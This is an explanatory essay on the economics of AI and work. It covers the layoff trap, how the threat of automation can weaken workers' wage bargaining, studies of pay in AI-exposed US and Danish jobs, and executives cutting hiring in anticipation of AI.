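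Firms can fall into this trap with impressive tools too. If the tool costs $15,000, the $35,000 saving exceeds the lost sales, so the firms would benefit from automating some jobs. Under the paper's assumptions about the cost of fitting AI into a business, each of the seven firms replaces 65% of its workers, though replacing 35% would maximize their joint profit. They gain about a quarter of the possible extra profit.

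With the $45,000 tool, firms as a group would do best not to automate at all, so the problem is worse with so-so automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on each automated task would fully correct it. A universal basic income or a tax on profits would not change the firms' incentive to automate.

### Does the trap hold up?

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas first assume that wages never change, then let them change. If dismissals push wages down, replacing people saves less and firms do less of it. The problem remains as long as firms still find automation worthwhile. It goes away only if wages fall close to the cost of the machines, in which case workers would keep their jobs on very low pay.

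The paper's assumptions about spending are harder to defend. In the basic model, owners spend none of their extra profits on the industry's products. When the paper assumes they spend some, the trap becomes milder but usually doesn't disappear. It can't disappear with the $45,000 tool, because even if the owners spent all of the $5,000 they save, that wouldn't make up for the $17,500 the industry loses in sales.

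But the firm also pays $45,000 for the tool, and that money goes to AI companies, chip makers and electricity suppliers, who spend some of it on wages. The model leaves this out, which is reasonable for a single industry, since a chip engineer's salary may never reach a call centre's clients. But then the model's assumption that workers spend half their income on the industry's products makes little sense. If they spend 2%, each dismissal costs the industry only $700 in sales, and the trap nearly disappears.

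Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that looking at one industry understates the danger, because layoffs in one industry reduce sales across the economy. That is true, and half of income is a plausible figure for the whole economy. But a model of the whole economy also has to count what AI suppliers, their employees and their shareholders spend and invest, and the paper does not count this.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also measure the harm in money rather than in what money buys. They find that an AI that produces more output per task makes the trap worse, though they acknowledge that lower prices would let people buy more with each dollar.

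Fornaro and Wolf do follow income around the whole economy and still find a version of the trap. In their model, machine owners save much more of their income than workers do, so moving income from workers to owners reduces spending. If the central bank leaves the inflation-adjusted interest rate unchanged, the rise in automation from 40% to 43% eventually lowers output by about 7%. If output starts at 100, workers' income falls from 60 to about 53, which is 57% of 93. Firms also invest less because they expect weak sales.

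The same automation gives workers 53 in this case and 62.7 if the central bank keeps everyone employed. Fornaro and Wolf do not predict a slump, and they think the outcome depends on policy. Lower interest rates can make up for the missing spending unless rates are already near zero. But lower rates can't prevent the early fall in pay, because at first firms will employ everyone only at a lower real wage. Employers seldom cut the number on a payslip, so real pay falls through rising prices.

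For now the layoff trap is a warning. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say its sign would be profits falling during mass layoffs, which would be hard to explain otherwise. They accept that job losses have not yet reached the scale the trap requires, and the low US unemployment rate supports that judgement.

The trap also depends on laid-off workers struggling to replace their income. If retraining and new kinds of work left them earning more than before, the result would reverse and firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this is unlikely, because people who lost jobs in earlier waves of automation suffered large, lasting falls in earnings. They also cite a 2024 study by David Autor and colleagues, which found that worker displacement has sped up over four decades while the creation of new kinds of work has not always kept pace.

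### Higher wages, smaller share

Other models from 2026 suggest that automation will raise wages even as workers' share of income falls. Both can happen because the average wage is output per worker multiplied by workers' share. If that share falls by 5% and output per worker rises by 10%, the average wage goes up.

In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Wabenga Yango, 2026), AI's effect on workers' pay depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily employers switch between people and AI when one becomes relatively cheaper. In this model, more AI lowers the workers' share of income if the elasticity is above 1, but lowers wages only if it is above about 3. Between these values, wages rise while the share falls. With an elasticity of 2, a 10% increase in the amount of AI raises output by 1.38% and wages by 0.35%, while the workers' share falls from 53% of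 income to about 52.5%.

Wages rise in this model but fall in the $45,000 example partly because Wabenga Yango models firms acquiring more or better AI, without machines taking over new tasks from people. The wage increase also depends on choosing an elasticity of 2. Wabenga Yango argues that values above 3 lie outside existing estimates, but those estimates may not hold for AI agents that can take over most of a job. In the extreme case where AI can replace people completely, wages fall in the model.

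Autor and Kausik (2026) make a bolder claim in *Resolving the automation paradox*. Using data from the United States and eleven other rich countries, they estimate that the workers' share of income is above the level that would maximise wages in all twelve, so more automation should raise average pay. For the United States, they find that a 1% fall in the workers' share raises wages by about 2.4%, and that the declining share accounted for about 16% of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

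The size of this estimate is a reason to doubt it. In the simple task model, with the stock of machines fixed, a wage gain that large would require machines that cost less than 1/200 as much as the people they replace. The estimate probably comes from how Autor and Kausik measure capital. Their equation compares dollars of capital with hours of work, so the result depends on the units, and counting capital in thousands of dollars can turn the predicted wage gain into a loss. The paper's logic is sound, and automation can raise wages while reducing the workers' share, but its numbers are weak evidence that this is happening in any particular country.

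Autor and Kausik also point out that average wages can rise while pay falls in some sectors, and that a smaller share of income for workers means more inequality, because relatively few people own most of the capital. Their result assumes that firms compete and that technology or investment reduces the workers' share. If the share falls because employers have gained more power over pay, Autor and Kausik expect wages to fall directly, with no rise in productivity to offset the loss.

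## Can the threat of AI lower pay before AI does the work?

An employer can gain power over pay by threatening to replace workers with a machine, even if it never buys one. This effect would not show up in layoff figures.

### A wage bargain with a machine in the background

Suppose a call-centre agent's work is worth 100 a day to the employer, and the agent could earn 60 elsewhere. Without an agreement, the employer gets nothing and the agent gets 60, so agreeing makes them 40 better off in total. If they split that gain equally, the agent earns 60 + 20 = 80 and the employer keeps 20.

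Now suppose the employer could use a chatbot that would bring in 10 a day after all its costs. The employer still prefers the agent, but can use the chatbot if the talks fail. The gain from staying together shrinks to 100 − 60 − 10 = 30. The agent's half is 15, so pay falls to 75. If the chatbot would bring in 20, pay falls to 70. Each extra 2 from the chatbot lowers the agent's pay by 1, down to a floor of 60. If the chatbot would bring in more than 40, the employer does better without the agent.

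Pay of 70 depends on both sides believing that the chatbot is worth 20, even if it is useless. Because they reach a deal, neither side finds out what it is really worth. A firm that replaces its agents with a useless chatbot will eventually notice what it has lost, but one that only mentions the chatbot in pay talks saves 10 a day on each agent without ever having to test it.

Workers may not believe the threat. Suppose the agent has tried the chatbot and thinks it worthless, while the employer believes it is worth 20. The agent asks for 80 and the employer offers 70. They can still make a deal, because the employer would pay up to 80 rather than switch to the chatbot, and the agent would accept anything above 60 rather than leave. The pay they agree on depends on who gives way. If the employer is bluffing, an agent who holds out can get the full 80.

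Holding out for higher pay is riskier when the employer believes the hype, because seeing through it then doesn't protect the worker. An employer who believes the chatbot is worth 30 will pay at most 70, so an agent who insists on 80 will lose the job even if the chatbot turns out to be useless.

Many employers set a wage without bargaining, and applicants take it or go elsewhere. The threat of AI can still lower pay in those jobs, because these employers have to worry mainly about workers leaving, and frightened workers may be slower to leave.

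### The threat across a whole economy

In *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations*, Leduc and Liu (2024), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, built this kind of bargain into a model of the US labour market. They started from the standard model of hiring, in which an unfilled vacancy is worth nothing to the firm, then made vacancies costly to create and let firms automate them.

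At the start of each quarter, a firm with an unfilled job learns what it would cost to install a machine. If the cost is lower than the benefit, the firm installs the machine and withdraws the vacancy. Otherwise it looks for a worker. When it finds one, the two split the gain equally, as in the call-centre example. If they don't reach a deal, the firm still has the vacancy and may automate the job later. The more likely that is, the less the worker gets, whether or not the firm ever installs a machine.

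Leduc and Liu were mainly interested in booms. Suppose a boom raises the value of the agent's work from 100 to 110, while the agent's pay elsewhere stays at 60. Without a chatbot, pay would rise from 80 to 85. But if the boom also raises the value of a chatbot from 10 to 16, pay rises only from 75 to 77. Wages in the model therefore lag behind productivity in booms.

The option to automate also makes opening a vacancy more attractive. Firms in the model may therefore hire more people, so pay can fall while employment holds steady or even rises.

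Economists have long puzzled over why hiring swings so widely in the United States while pay barely moves. Leduc and Liu fitted the model to US data on unemployment, vacancies, pay and productivity from 1985 to 2018. They estimated that without the threat of automation, swings in the ratio of vacancies to unemployed people would be 36% smaller relative to swings in pay. They also compared industries over two decades. When computing equipment became cheaper, industries more open to automation had larger increases in vacancies and larger falls in real wages. This held after they allowed for differences in union membership and in how easily firms could move work abroad.

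The 36% figure measures how much pay and hiring fluctuate, so it doesn't show how far the threat has lowered pay on average. Other explanations for sluggish pay could fit the same history. Firms in the model also know what a machine is worth, so the model describes a well-founded threat. Applying it to hype relies on the logic of bargaining, in which a mistaken belief about a machine's worth can lower pay as well as a correct one.

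### What earlier automation did to pay

Before generative AI, only a few economists had tried to measure the effect of the threat of automation separately from that of automation itself. In *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, Arnoud (2019) combined US survey data on pay with an index of how easily a machine could do each job. Arnoud found that the possibility of automation lowered wages even where employers had not adopted the technology. Pay also rose less with experience in threatened occupations. The effect was larger in labour markets with more union members, perhaps because unions had won pay above what workers could get elsewhere. In the example, an agent paid 80 could lose 20, but one paid 60 could lose nothing.

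In *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power*, Byambasuren (2025) used records from German manufacturing plants between 1997 and 2018 to estimate the gap between what an extra worker brings in and what the plant pays. On average, workers received 79 cents of each extra euro they produced. Byambasuren then tested whether the gap widened in districts whose mix of industries made industrial robots more likely to arrive. Because German firms might buy robots for reasons that also affect pay, the study predicted robot use from what happened in the same industries in six other European countries.

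Across Germany, the threat of robots had no clear effect on the gap or on average pay. The gap did widen for workers doing routine tasks in parts of East Germany with weak unions. Byambasuren suggests that these workers had fewer employers to choose from and were reluctant to move away. Most big car plants are in the west, so workers in the east may have faced the prospect of robots more than robots themselves. This pattern fits a threat effect, but it appears in one subgroup among many. The broader estimate for routine workers in East Germany is also essentially indistinguishable from zero under the stricter margins of error designed for studies of this kind.

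Arnoud found more harm where unions were strong, while Byambasuren found more where they were weak. Both could be right, since a union can win extra pay that a threat then erodes, and can also stop an employer from acting on the threat. But with only one unpublished paper on each side, it is too early to say whether unions protect workers from this kind of threat.

Workers may also react by organising. *Workers' Responses to the Threat of Automation* (Golin and Rauh, first published in 2022) describes an experiment with almost 4,300 American workers. Almost 40% of them thought they had more than a 50% chance of losing their job to robots, algorithms or AI within ten years. The researchers then told some of the workers, chosen at random, what people in similar jobs expected. Those who learned that others were more worried became much more likely to say they would join a union, but no more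 likely to plan to retrain or change occupation.

If workers acted on their stated intentions, fear of automation could strengthen their bargaining position instead of weakening it. But the experiment measured only intentions, and American workers who want a union often don't get one.

### Do people who feel threatened ask for less?

The threat of AI can lower pay only if workers feel less secure and demand less. The most direct evidence that they do comes from *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026), a study of 8,234 adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, published in November by researchers from Oxford and Google DeepMind. Jacobs asked people in work how large a guaranteed income, as a percentage of their current salary, would persuade them to quit. People who thought AI was more likely to automate their job asked for less. The figure fell by two to four percentage points for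 each standard deviation of extra worry, which is roughly the difference between an average worker and one more worried than five in six.

That effect is small. The agent earning 80 a day would leave if pay fell below 60. If that threshold dropped by the same 2% to 4% of salary, or 1.6 to 3.2 a day, an equal split would lower pay by half that amount, or about 1% to 2%.

The survey also didn't ask what people would demand from an employer. Someone who expects the job to vanish in three years gives up less by quitting now, so they could reasonably accept a smaller buyout without being a weaker negotiator. Jacobs notes that the direction of causation is unknown, since pessimists might both ask for less and expect AI to replace them.

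Fear of this kind has become more common in the United States, though most workers still don't report it. The Boston Fed's *Workers’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* draws on surveys of about 1,300 household heads in December 2024 and again in December 2025. The share who worried about losing their own job to AI rose from 5% to just over 10%, while 60% expected AI to bring layoffs or fewer workers to their industry. The expectation of industry cuts may matter more for pay. A worker who feels safe but expects the rest of the industry to shrink sees fewer other jobs to move to, which lowers the 60 in the example.

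The Boston Fed's researchers also asked people whether AI had made them more productive, and those who gave neutral answers were the most worried. About 21% of them feared for their jobs, compared with about 6% of those who reported the largest gains. The neutral group tended to use AI for some of their tasks without gaining much from it. Only 3.1% of them said AI had made them more likely to ask for a raise, compared with 14% of those with the largest gains. So-so automation, which saves firms the least, may therefore also worry workers the most.

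But fear can't be the only reason workers don't ask for more pay. Those who strongly disagreed that AI had made them more productive were also unlikely to ask, though they worried roughly as little as the most productive group. AI had probably changed little for them.

### What happened to pay in exposed jobs

The most thorough study of generative AI and pay, *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026), came out in August. It uses two US datasets, both limited to office-heavy industries such as information, finance and professional services.

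One data source was a government survey of pay and employment by occupation and industry, which let the researchers follow 431 occupations in 37 industries from 2018 to 2025. They based each occupation's exposure to AI on what the job involved before ChatGPT. They compared more and less exposed occupations in the same industry and year, so a slump that hit a whole industry would not distort the result. They also allowed for how common remote work was in each occupation, because many exposed jobs are easy to do from home and went through a separate upheaval after the pandemic.

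Pay in the more and less exposed occupations moved together until 2022, and then the more exposed ones fell behind. Azar and colleagues found that by 2025, real median pay in an occupation more exposed than 90% of the others had fallen 4.9% relative to pay in one more exposed than only 10%. They found no detectable change in employment.

The other data came from Revelio, a company that compiles online CVs and job adverts. These data run up to June 2026 and allow comparisons between jobs within the same firm and year. In the same comparison, advertised pay fell by 8.7% and starting pay for new positions fell by 10.8%. Larger effects on new jobs make sense, since offering a new recruit lower pay is much easier than cutting the pay of existing staff.

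By 2026, starting pay was about 7.5% lower for junior positions and 3.2% lower for mid-level ones, with no clear effect for senior ones. Among workers in junior positions, the estimated fall was largest for those over 40. The payroll records that Brynjolfsson and colleagues used show a fall in employment only among the youngest workers, so the pressure on pay seems to have affected a wider group than the fall in employment did.

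The rate at which people in exposed jobs moved straight from one employer to another also fell by 2.8 percentage points a year, or 29% of its level before ChatGPT. They were no more likely to leave work altogether. Changing employers is one of the main ways people get a raise, and the possibility that they will leave puts pressure on their current employer to pay more.

Azar and colleagues then tested whether that pressure had weakened, by estimating how strongly departures respond to pay. Before ChatGPT, in the most exposed fifth of jobs, a 1% higher wage reduced departures by about 5.2%. Afterwards it reduced them by only about 2.9%. If workers barely react to lower pay, an employer can pay less without losing them. In a standard model of pay-setting, the gap between what a worker brings in and what the employer pays, as a share of pay, is

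gap = 1 / (2 × percentage fall in departures from a 1% higher wage)

For the most exposed fifth, this gives a gap of about 10% before ChatGPT and 17% after. Someone who brings in 100 would have earned about 91 before and 85.5 after, a cut of about 6%. Azar and colleagues stress that this is an illustration, because real employers also bargain, follow pay scales and worry about fairness.

Under the same formula, pay in the least exposed fifth of jobs falls from about 79 to 72.5 for someone who brings in 100, a cut of about 8%. That is a larger pay cut than the formula implies for the most exposed workers, even though the gap grew proportionally most in their jobs, as Azar and colleagues emphasise. Employers may well have gained power over pay in all these industries, but that alone can't explain why exposed workers fell behind the others.

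The direction of the main wage result is fairly secure. It holds when exposure is measured differently and when the comparison is between jobs in the same occupation at the same firm. Its size is less certain. The 4.9% gap for 2025 and the 4.6% average since ChatGPT depend on a weighting method that makes exposed and less exposed occupations more alike. The average shrinks to about 1.3% with simpler weights and grows to almost 7% with another method. The trend also differs between the two data sources. In the government survey, the gap narrowed from 6.7% in 2024 to 4.9% in 2025, while the gap in starting pay kept widening into 2026.

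### Why other studies disagree

Edlich and Slok's estimate of a 6.5% gap also covers the years up to 2025. Like Azar and colleagues, they find that pay suffered most among low-paid occupations. In the lowest-paid quarter of occupations, pay in the highly exposed jobs fell about 10% behind, and there was no clear effect in the highest-paid quarter. They estimate the total loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

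They conclude that firms cut pay and kept jobs, but some of their results don't fit that. In service occupations, employment in the exposed jobs fell by roughly a quarter relative to the rest, while pay fell by about a fifth. In the second-lowest pay group, employment fell by about 40%. Effects this large are hard to believe from a technology in its first three years, and a few occupations can strongly affect the results when only 11 count as highly exposed. If the estimates are right, though, the fall in both pay and employment would suggest that employers needed fewer of these workers.

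The pay gap between more and less exposed jobs can also widen because pay rises in the comparison group, even if nobody in an exposed job loses anything. Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* notes that data-centre construction has created strong demand for electricians and builders, whose jobs have little exposure to AI. Azar and colleagues largely avoid this problem because they left out the construction industry.

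Vanguard research published in December 2025 suggests the opposite. It counted roughly 100 occupations as the most exposed to AI (Fortune, 2025). Between 2023 and 2025, real wages rose 3.8% in those occupations and 0.7% in the others (Washington Examiner). Before the pandemic, real pay growth in the exposed group was only 0.1% (KEYT).

The choice of starting date could explain much of the difference. Vanguard's economist left out 2020 to 2022 because the job market was so unusual then, and measured recent growth from mid-2023, while Azar and colleagues measured changes from 2022. If pay in exposed jobs dropped early and then partly recovered, Vanguard's figures would include the recovery but not the drop. The government data show some sign of this, since the gap narrowed between 2024 and 2025.

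Vanguard also compared exposed occupations with all others, across industries. That comparison could miss an analyst at a booming software company who got a good raise but still fell behind less exposed colleagues. Vanguard's figures are fair evidence against the claim that pay in exposed jobs is collapsing. They are less useful for working out how AI affected that pay, because Vanguard did not try to separate AI from everything else that affected the industries where people in those jobs work.

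The strongest evidence against an effect on pay comes from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including software development, accounting and customer support. They linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours up to December 2024. They compared workers who used AI chatbots with similar workers who didn't, before and after the tools arrived, and did the same for workplaces that encouraged chatbots and those that didn't.

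They found no difference in earnings or hours, and their estimates rule out average effects larger than 2% in either direction. They also found no difference among people who used chatbots every day, or in any of the 11 occupations, including those where employers and workers negotiate pay individually. Many people did take on new tasks, such as checking AI output. Some chatbot users moved into better-paid occupations, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other workers, but there were too few of them to raise the average.

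These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI lowers pay at the firms that use it, but they provide much less evidence about whether the threat of AI lowers pay. The threat could affect pay even at a firm without chatbots, because the firm and its accountants know it could buy them next month. If the threat lowers pay for all accountants equally, comparing those who use AI with those who don't won't reveal the effect. This is why Byambasuren studied districts rather than individual firms.

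The American and Danish findings could therefore both be right. Azar and colleagues compared whole occupations, so they would detect a fall in pay that affects adopters and non-adopters alike. The countries also differ, and the Danish records stop at the end of 2024, but timing alone is a weak explanation because the gap in the American government data was widest that year.

### Is it a threat, or weaker demand?

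A threat effect would lower pay without reducing jobs, but other causes can do the same. In the call-centre example, three different changes each cut the agent's pay from 80 to 75.

| What changes | Value of the agent's work | Pay elsewhere | Value of the chatbot | Agent's pay | Left for the employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 60 | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| The employer could use a chatbot | 100 | 60 | 10 | 75 | 25 |
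| Customers pay less for the service | 90 | 60 | 0 | 75 | 15 |
| Other employers offer less | 100 | 50 | 0 | 75 | 25 |

The agent keeps the job in every row, so we can't tell from stable employment which row happened. Customers might pay less because AI already does part of the work, or because business is slow for reasons unrelated to AI. Other employers might offer less for either reason, or because they expect to need fewer agents soon.

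Fewer moves between jobs aren't conclusive evidence of a threat effect either. Axios suggests that constant talk of replacement could scare people away from changing jobs or asking for more money, but people also move less when there are fewer offers. Azar and colleagues say their estimates can't distinguish between firms needing less of this work, firms becoming choosier and workers finding it hard to switch to other fields.

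The last column of the table helps distinguish a threat from weaker demand. When a threat lowers pay, each agent becomes more profitable to employ, so hiring should hold steady or rise, as it can in Leduc and Liu's model. When customers pay less, each agent becomes less profitable, so hiring should fall. Hiring of young people in exposed jobs has fallen, which fits weaker demand better than a threat alone, at least for beginners. A threat remains plausible for older workers in junior positions, whose pay fell without a matching fall in employment.

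Azar and colleagues used CVs to divide jobs by whether anyone in the same occupation, firm and city reported skills in generative AI. The fall in starting pay linked to AI exposure was more than two and a half times as large where someone did as where nobody did. That suggests much of the fall has to do with AI spreading into the work itself. But there was a fall even where nobody listed such skills, and CVs are a poor guide to what firms use. People who listed AI skills earned 8% to 9% more than comparable colleagues, so employers seem to value the skill even as pay falls in the jobs where it spreads.

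In American office work, pay in jobs exposed to AI has probably fallen a few per cent behind pay in other jobs. Weaker demand explains part of that, and fear of AI may explain some of the rest, but no study has yet measured how much.

### Is employer power the real cause?

In the Economic Policy Institute's *The pressing threat to workers isn’t AI, it’s unbalanced employer power*, Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer blame slow wage growth on policy choices rather than technology: the decline of unions, a falling real minimum wage and economic policy that gave too little priority to low unemployment. They point out that productivity growth, the most direct sign of new technology at work, was slowing during much of the period of slow wage growth. When productivity grew faster, unemployment was usually lower and wages rose more quickly for more people.

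They accept that employers could use AI to control workers and hold down pay, but think this depends on how much power workers have. The bargaining example supports this view. The chatbot lowers pay only because the agent has few good alternatives. If low unemployment or better benefits raised the value of those alternatives from 60 to 70, the agent would earn 80 again, even if the employer could still fall back on a chatbot worth 10.

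A threat effect is also a form of employer power, so the two explanations overlap. In the table, moving from the first row to the second requires both a chatbot and an employer able to use it as leverage, so it makes little sense to ask which is the real cause.

But the institute's history explains less of what has happened since 2022. Unions had been declining for decades by then, and the federal minimum wage matters little to programmers and financial analysts. Neither changed suddenly at the end of that year in a way that mainly affected the jobs a chatbot could do. Long-standing employer power can explain why employers were able to hold down exposed workers' pay, but something else must have made it fall behind that of less exposed workers in the same industries.

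The proposed remedies don't depend on settling this. Bivens recommends stronger social insurance, easier union organising and low unemployment. Better benefits and low unemployment would improve workers' options if they left their jobs, which would protect the agent equally well whether or not the chatbot works.

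## Do employers cut jobs because of what they expect AI to do?

An employer who expects AI to take over a job next year has a reason to cut it this year, even if no tool can do the work yet.

### Why a belief can stop a hire

Suppose a call centre is thinking of taking on a trainee. Training costs 30, and for three years the trainee then brings in 15 a year more than their pay. That adds up to 45, so the centre gains 15. But if AI takes over the role after one year, the trainee has brought in only 15 and the centre loses 15. If the manager thinks the probability of this is p, the expected gain from hiring is

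(1 − p) × 15 − p × 15 = 15 − 30p

The expected gain falls to zero when p reaches one half. Two managers assessing the same chatbot could therefore make different decisions. One who puts the risk at 40% expects to gain 3 and hires the trainee, while one who puts it at 60% expects to lose 3 and leaves the post empty.

The break-even point depends heavily on the details of the job.

| Change to the example | Expected gain from hiring | The manager stops hiring when p passes |
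|---|---|---|
| None | 15 − 30p | 50% |
| Training costs 40 | 5 − 30p | 17% |
| Dismissing the trainee costs 10 | 15 − 40p | 38% |
| The trainee accepts 5 a year less | 30 − 40p | 75% |
| AI would take over after two years, not one | 15 − 15p | Never |

Whether a manager hires a trainee depends heavily on how soon they expect AI to take over the job. If that happens after two years, the trainee's work will already have covered the cost of training, so even a manager who is certain it will happen loses nothing by hiring. Forecasts about AI have exaggerated the speed of change more than anything else.

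The fourth row connects this route with the threat effect. A trainee frightened enough to accept lower pay may get a job that the manager would otherwise have left empty, so the same expectation can lower pay at one firm and leave a job unfilled at another.

A manager who can wait needs even less confidence that AI will take the role. Suppose the centre would normally fill this post again every three years, earning an average of 5 a year from it. Leaving it open for a year and then deciding saves 15 if AI arrives and costs 5 if it doesn't. If p is the probability that AI arrives, waiting is better when 15p > 5 × (1 − p), or when p is above one quarter. So a manager who thinks AI will probably not take the role can still have good reason to put off hiring.

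Once an agent is trained, the centre can't recover the 30 it spent on training. The agent brings in 15 this year whatever happens next year, so dismissing them early would only lose the centre that 15. Expectations alone should therefore reduce hiring much more than they cause layoffs, and most of the harm should fall on people looking for their first job.

### Firing costs and early shrinking

Laws and union contracts that make dismissals expensive protect people who already have jobs. Huetsch (2024), in *Technological Change and Unions*, argues that these rules also lead firms to shrink before the technology arrives. A firm that expects to need fewer people later can avoid some dismissals by not hiring now. This is especially attractive if each dismissal costs more when a firm makes many at once.

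Suppose a firm expects to need ten fewer people next year, and that dismissing n people at once costs n × n. Dismissing ten would cost 100. If five people quit this year and the firm doesn't replace them, it has to dismiss only five, which costs 25. It also avoids training five recruits on whom it would lose 15 each. Dismissing five trained people a year early would be worse, because the firm would save 50 in dismissal costs but lose 75 worth of work.

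Huetsch tested the argument on American workers in routine manual jobs, comparing metropolitan areas with strong and weak unions since 1980. In the first ten years, the share of workers under 30 employed in these jobs fell by an extra 11% in the highly unionised areas. Their pay fell by an extra 9% relative to the average for that kind of work. Total routine manual employment also fell faster there at first, but the decline in less unionised areas had mostly caught up by 2020. Firing costs seem to have affected who lost out and how soon, but made little difference to how many jobs were eventually lost.

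Highly unionised areas differed from others in many ways in the 1980s, so unions may not explain the whole gap. Firms in Huetsch's model also correctly foresee how cheap machines will become. The argument applies to hype only if firms would respond the same way to a forecast that turned out to be wrong, which seems likely, since they can't tell whether a forecast is right when they decide.

Firing costs can still save jobs overall. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI workers cost 70% of a human wage and apply for the same openings as people. The simulated economy starts with 250 positions. When dismissing someone is fairly cheap, the arrival of AI reduces human employment by about 12 people. When firing costs are high enough to rule out dismissals, it still falls by 5, entirely because AI workers fill openings. AI is already competing for the work in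 this simulation, so the remaining losses come from its price, not from what firms expect.

### What executives say they have already done

The best-known evidence that employers cut jobs because of what they expect AI to do comes from a December 2025 survey of 1,006 senior executives in 11 countries and 32 industries. Thomas Davenport, a professor at Babson College, and Laks Srinivasan, who runs the Return on AI Institute, conducted the survey and reported the results in *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential—Not Its Performance*, published in Harvard Business Review in January 2026.

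More than 600 executives said their companies had laid people off because of what they expected AI to be able to do, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claimed 1,100% increase in AI-driven layoffs in 2025 might be misleading*. Another 29% said they had reduced hiring for the same reason, and only 2% said they had made large layoffs because of AI they had already put to use.

The institute's report concludes from this that cuts in anticipation of AI are thirty times as common as cuts due to its use. That ratio is too high, because the 2% includes only large cuts. A firm that laid off three people after installing a chatbot that worked would not count towards the 2%. HCAMag's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential* also quotes the report's phrase "actual or planned headcount reductions", so some of the 60% may not have cut anyone yet.

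Another widely quoted figure from the survey, reported in HRTech Cube's *Study*, is that nearly 90% of organisations have reduced or frozen hiring in anticipation of AI. This seems to be the sum of the 60% that reported layoffs and the 29% that reported only reduced hiring.

These figures are also shares of companies, so they are a poor measure of how many jobs were cut. A bank that closes one team of six counts the same as one that dismisses a tenth of its staff. Layoffs in the United States stayed low through 2026, so if most large companies did cut jobs in anticipation of AI, the typical cut must have been small.

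By contrast, more than 90% of executives in the central banks' surveys said that adopting AI had made no difference to how many people they employed. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They asked how adopting AI had "affected the number of employees in your business over the past three years".

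Part of the disagreement comes from the wording. An executive who has frozen hiring because of what AI might do next year could truthfully say that adopting AI has had no effect on staff numbers. But this is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 60% and less than 10%. Yotzov and colleagues have the stronger method. Central bank or university staff checked most respondents' identities before recruiting them by telephone, and nobody was paid. Yotzov and colleagues note that impostors can make up as much as 80% of respondents in paid online surveys of groups such as senior executives. Another reason for caution about the most dramatic figures in Davenport and Srinivasan's report is that it recommends more training, and their institute works with a management training company.

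De Lima, Johnston and Malin, of S&P Global, report that 24% of enterprises name a smaller headcount as a goal of adopting AI, compared with 64% for more efficient processes and 59% for more productive employees. They also report that AI's overall effect on employment has turned modestly negative, after being neutral to slightly positive in an earlier report.

### What executives expect to do

Yotzov and colleagues then asked about the next three years, and the share expecting no effect on employment fell to 63%. Another 18% expected AI to reduce their staff by less than 5%, and 8% expected a larger fall. Counting each small change as 2.5% and each large one as 7.5%, the researchers calculated an average expected fall of 0.7% over three years, or about 1.75 million jobs by 2028 across the four countries.

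For a firm with 1,000 employees, that is seven fewer jobs. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026) also reports that about two thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people. This split comes only from British firms that answered an extra question in January 2026 and already expected AI to reduce their staff. It fits the hiring example well, but it's weak evidence about the other three countries.

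American and British executives expect the largest falls in employment, at 1.2% and 1.4%. German executives expect much smaller ones, and Yotzov and colleagues suggest that stricter labour regulation could be the reason. The German result fits poorly with Huetsch's argument, which implies that firms facing high dismissal costs should start shrinking sooner. It doesn't refute the argument, because German firms may expect AI to arrive later.

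Employees are more hopeful. In a parallel survey of about 3,000 Americans, they expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5% over three years. One possible reason is that an unfilled job is much harder for colleagues to notice than a layoff.

*Will AI Replace Juniors?* reports the most recent survey, which covers 1,435 German firms with at least five employees, in manufacturing and in information-heavy services such as software and consulting. Between June and August 2026, managers answered a question about how "the availability of AI applications will affect the number of employees hired" over the next two years. This wording is useful because it also applies to firms that have never adopted AI.

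For entry-level staff, 31.3% of managers expected to hire fewer people and 5.5% expected to hire more. For experienced staff, the figures were 24.9% and 10.1%. These are also shares of firms, and *Will AI Replace Juniors?* notes that a few firms hiring many more people could outweigh many firms hiring slightly fewer.

Managers' answers also depended on how business was going. At firms where revenue had fallen in the last quarter and was expected to fall again, 41.9% of managers thought AI would reduce their entry-level hiring, compared with 28.5% at firms with steady or mixed revenue. The gap remained when the researchers compared firms of similar size in the same industry, though only 129 firms were in the group with falling revenue.

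AI is no more capable at a firm with falling sales, but a manager there may be looking harder for savings, or may be gloomy about everything, including AI. Some may be citing AI as a respectable reason for hiring cuts they would have made anyway. If a similar pattern holds for cuts that have already happened, weak demand caused some of the cuts that executives attribute to AI. Growing firms were more likely than the middle group to expect AI to increase hiring, and also more likely to expect it to reduce hiring.

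The same survey included an experiment on when managers would choose AI over a new recruit. Half the firms imagined needing long-term help with standardised work, such as data maintenance. The rest imagined needing help with work that calls for judgement, such as preparing individual recommendations. On a scale from 1 to 5, willingness to use AI instead of hiring averaged 3.2 for the standardised work and about half a point less for the work calling for judgement. So managers consider what the job involves, rather than treating AI as a general replacement for juniors.

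Managers who used AI often, or whose firms used more kinds of it, were more willing to use it instead of hiring someone. This is mild evidence that managers' expectations rest on what the tools can do, since we might expect experience to reduce their willingness if it came mainly from sales talk. The evidence is only mild because people who were already enthusiastic about AI would also use it more.

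### Forecasts and what followed

Expectations about staff cuts have often been larger than the cuts. Vanessa Parli of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI told CIO Dive that this has happened before. In a New York Fed survey reported on its blog, Liberty Street Economics, close to 10% of manufacturers using AI expected to reduce hiring because of it within six months, though none had done so yet. Some firms had hired more people because of AI, including 11% of the service firms. In March, Fortune (2026) reported on a survey of chief financial officers whose plans implied nine times as many AI-related layoffs in 2026 as in 2025. Smaller firms in that survey suggested they might hire more.

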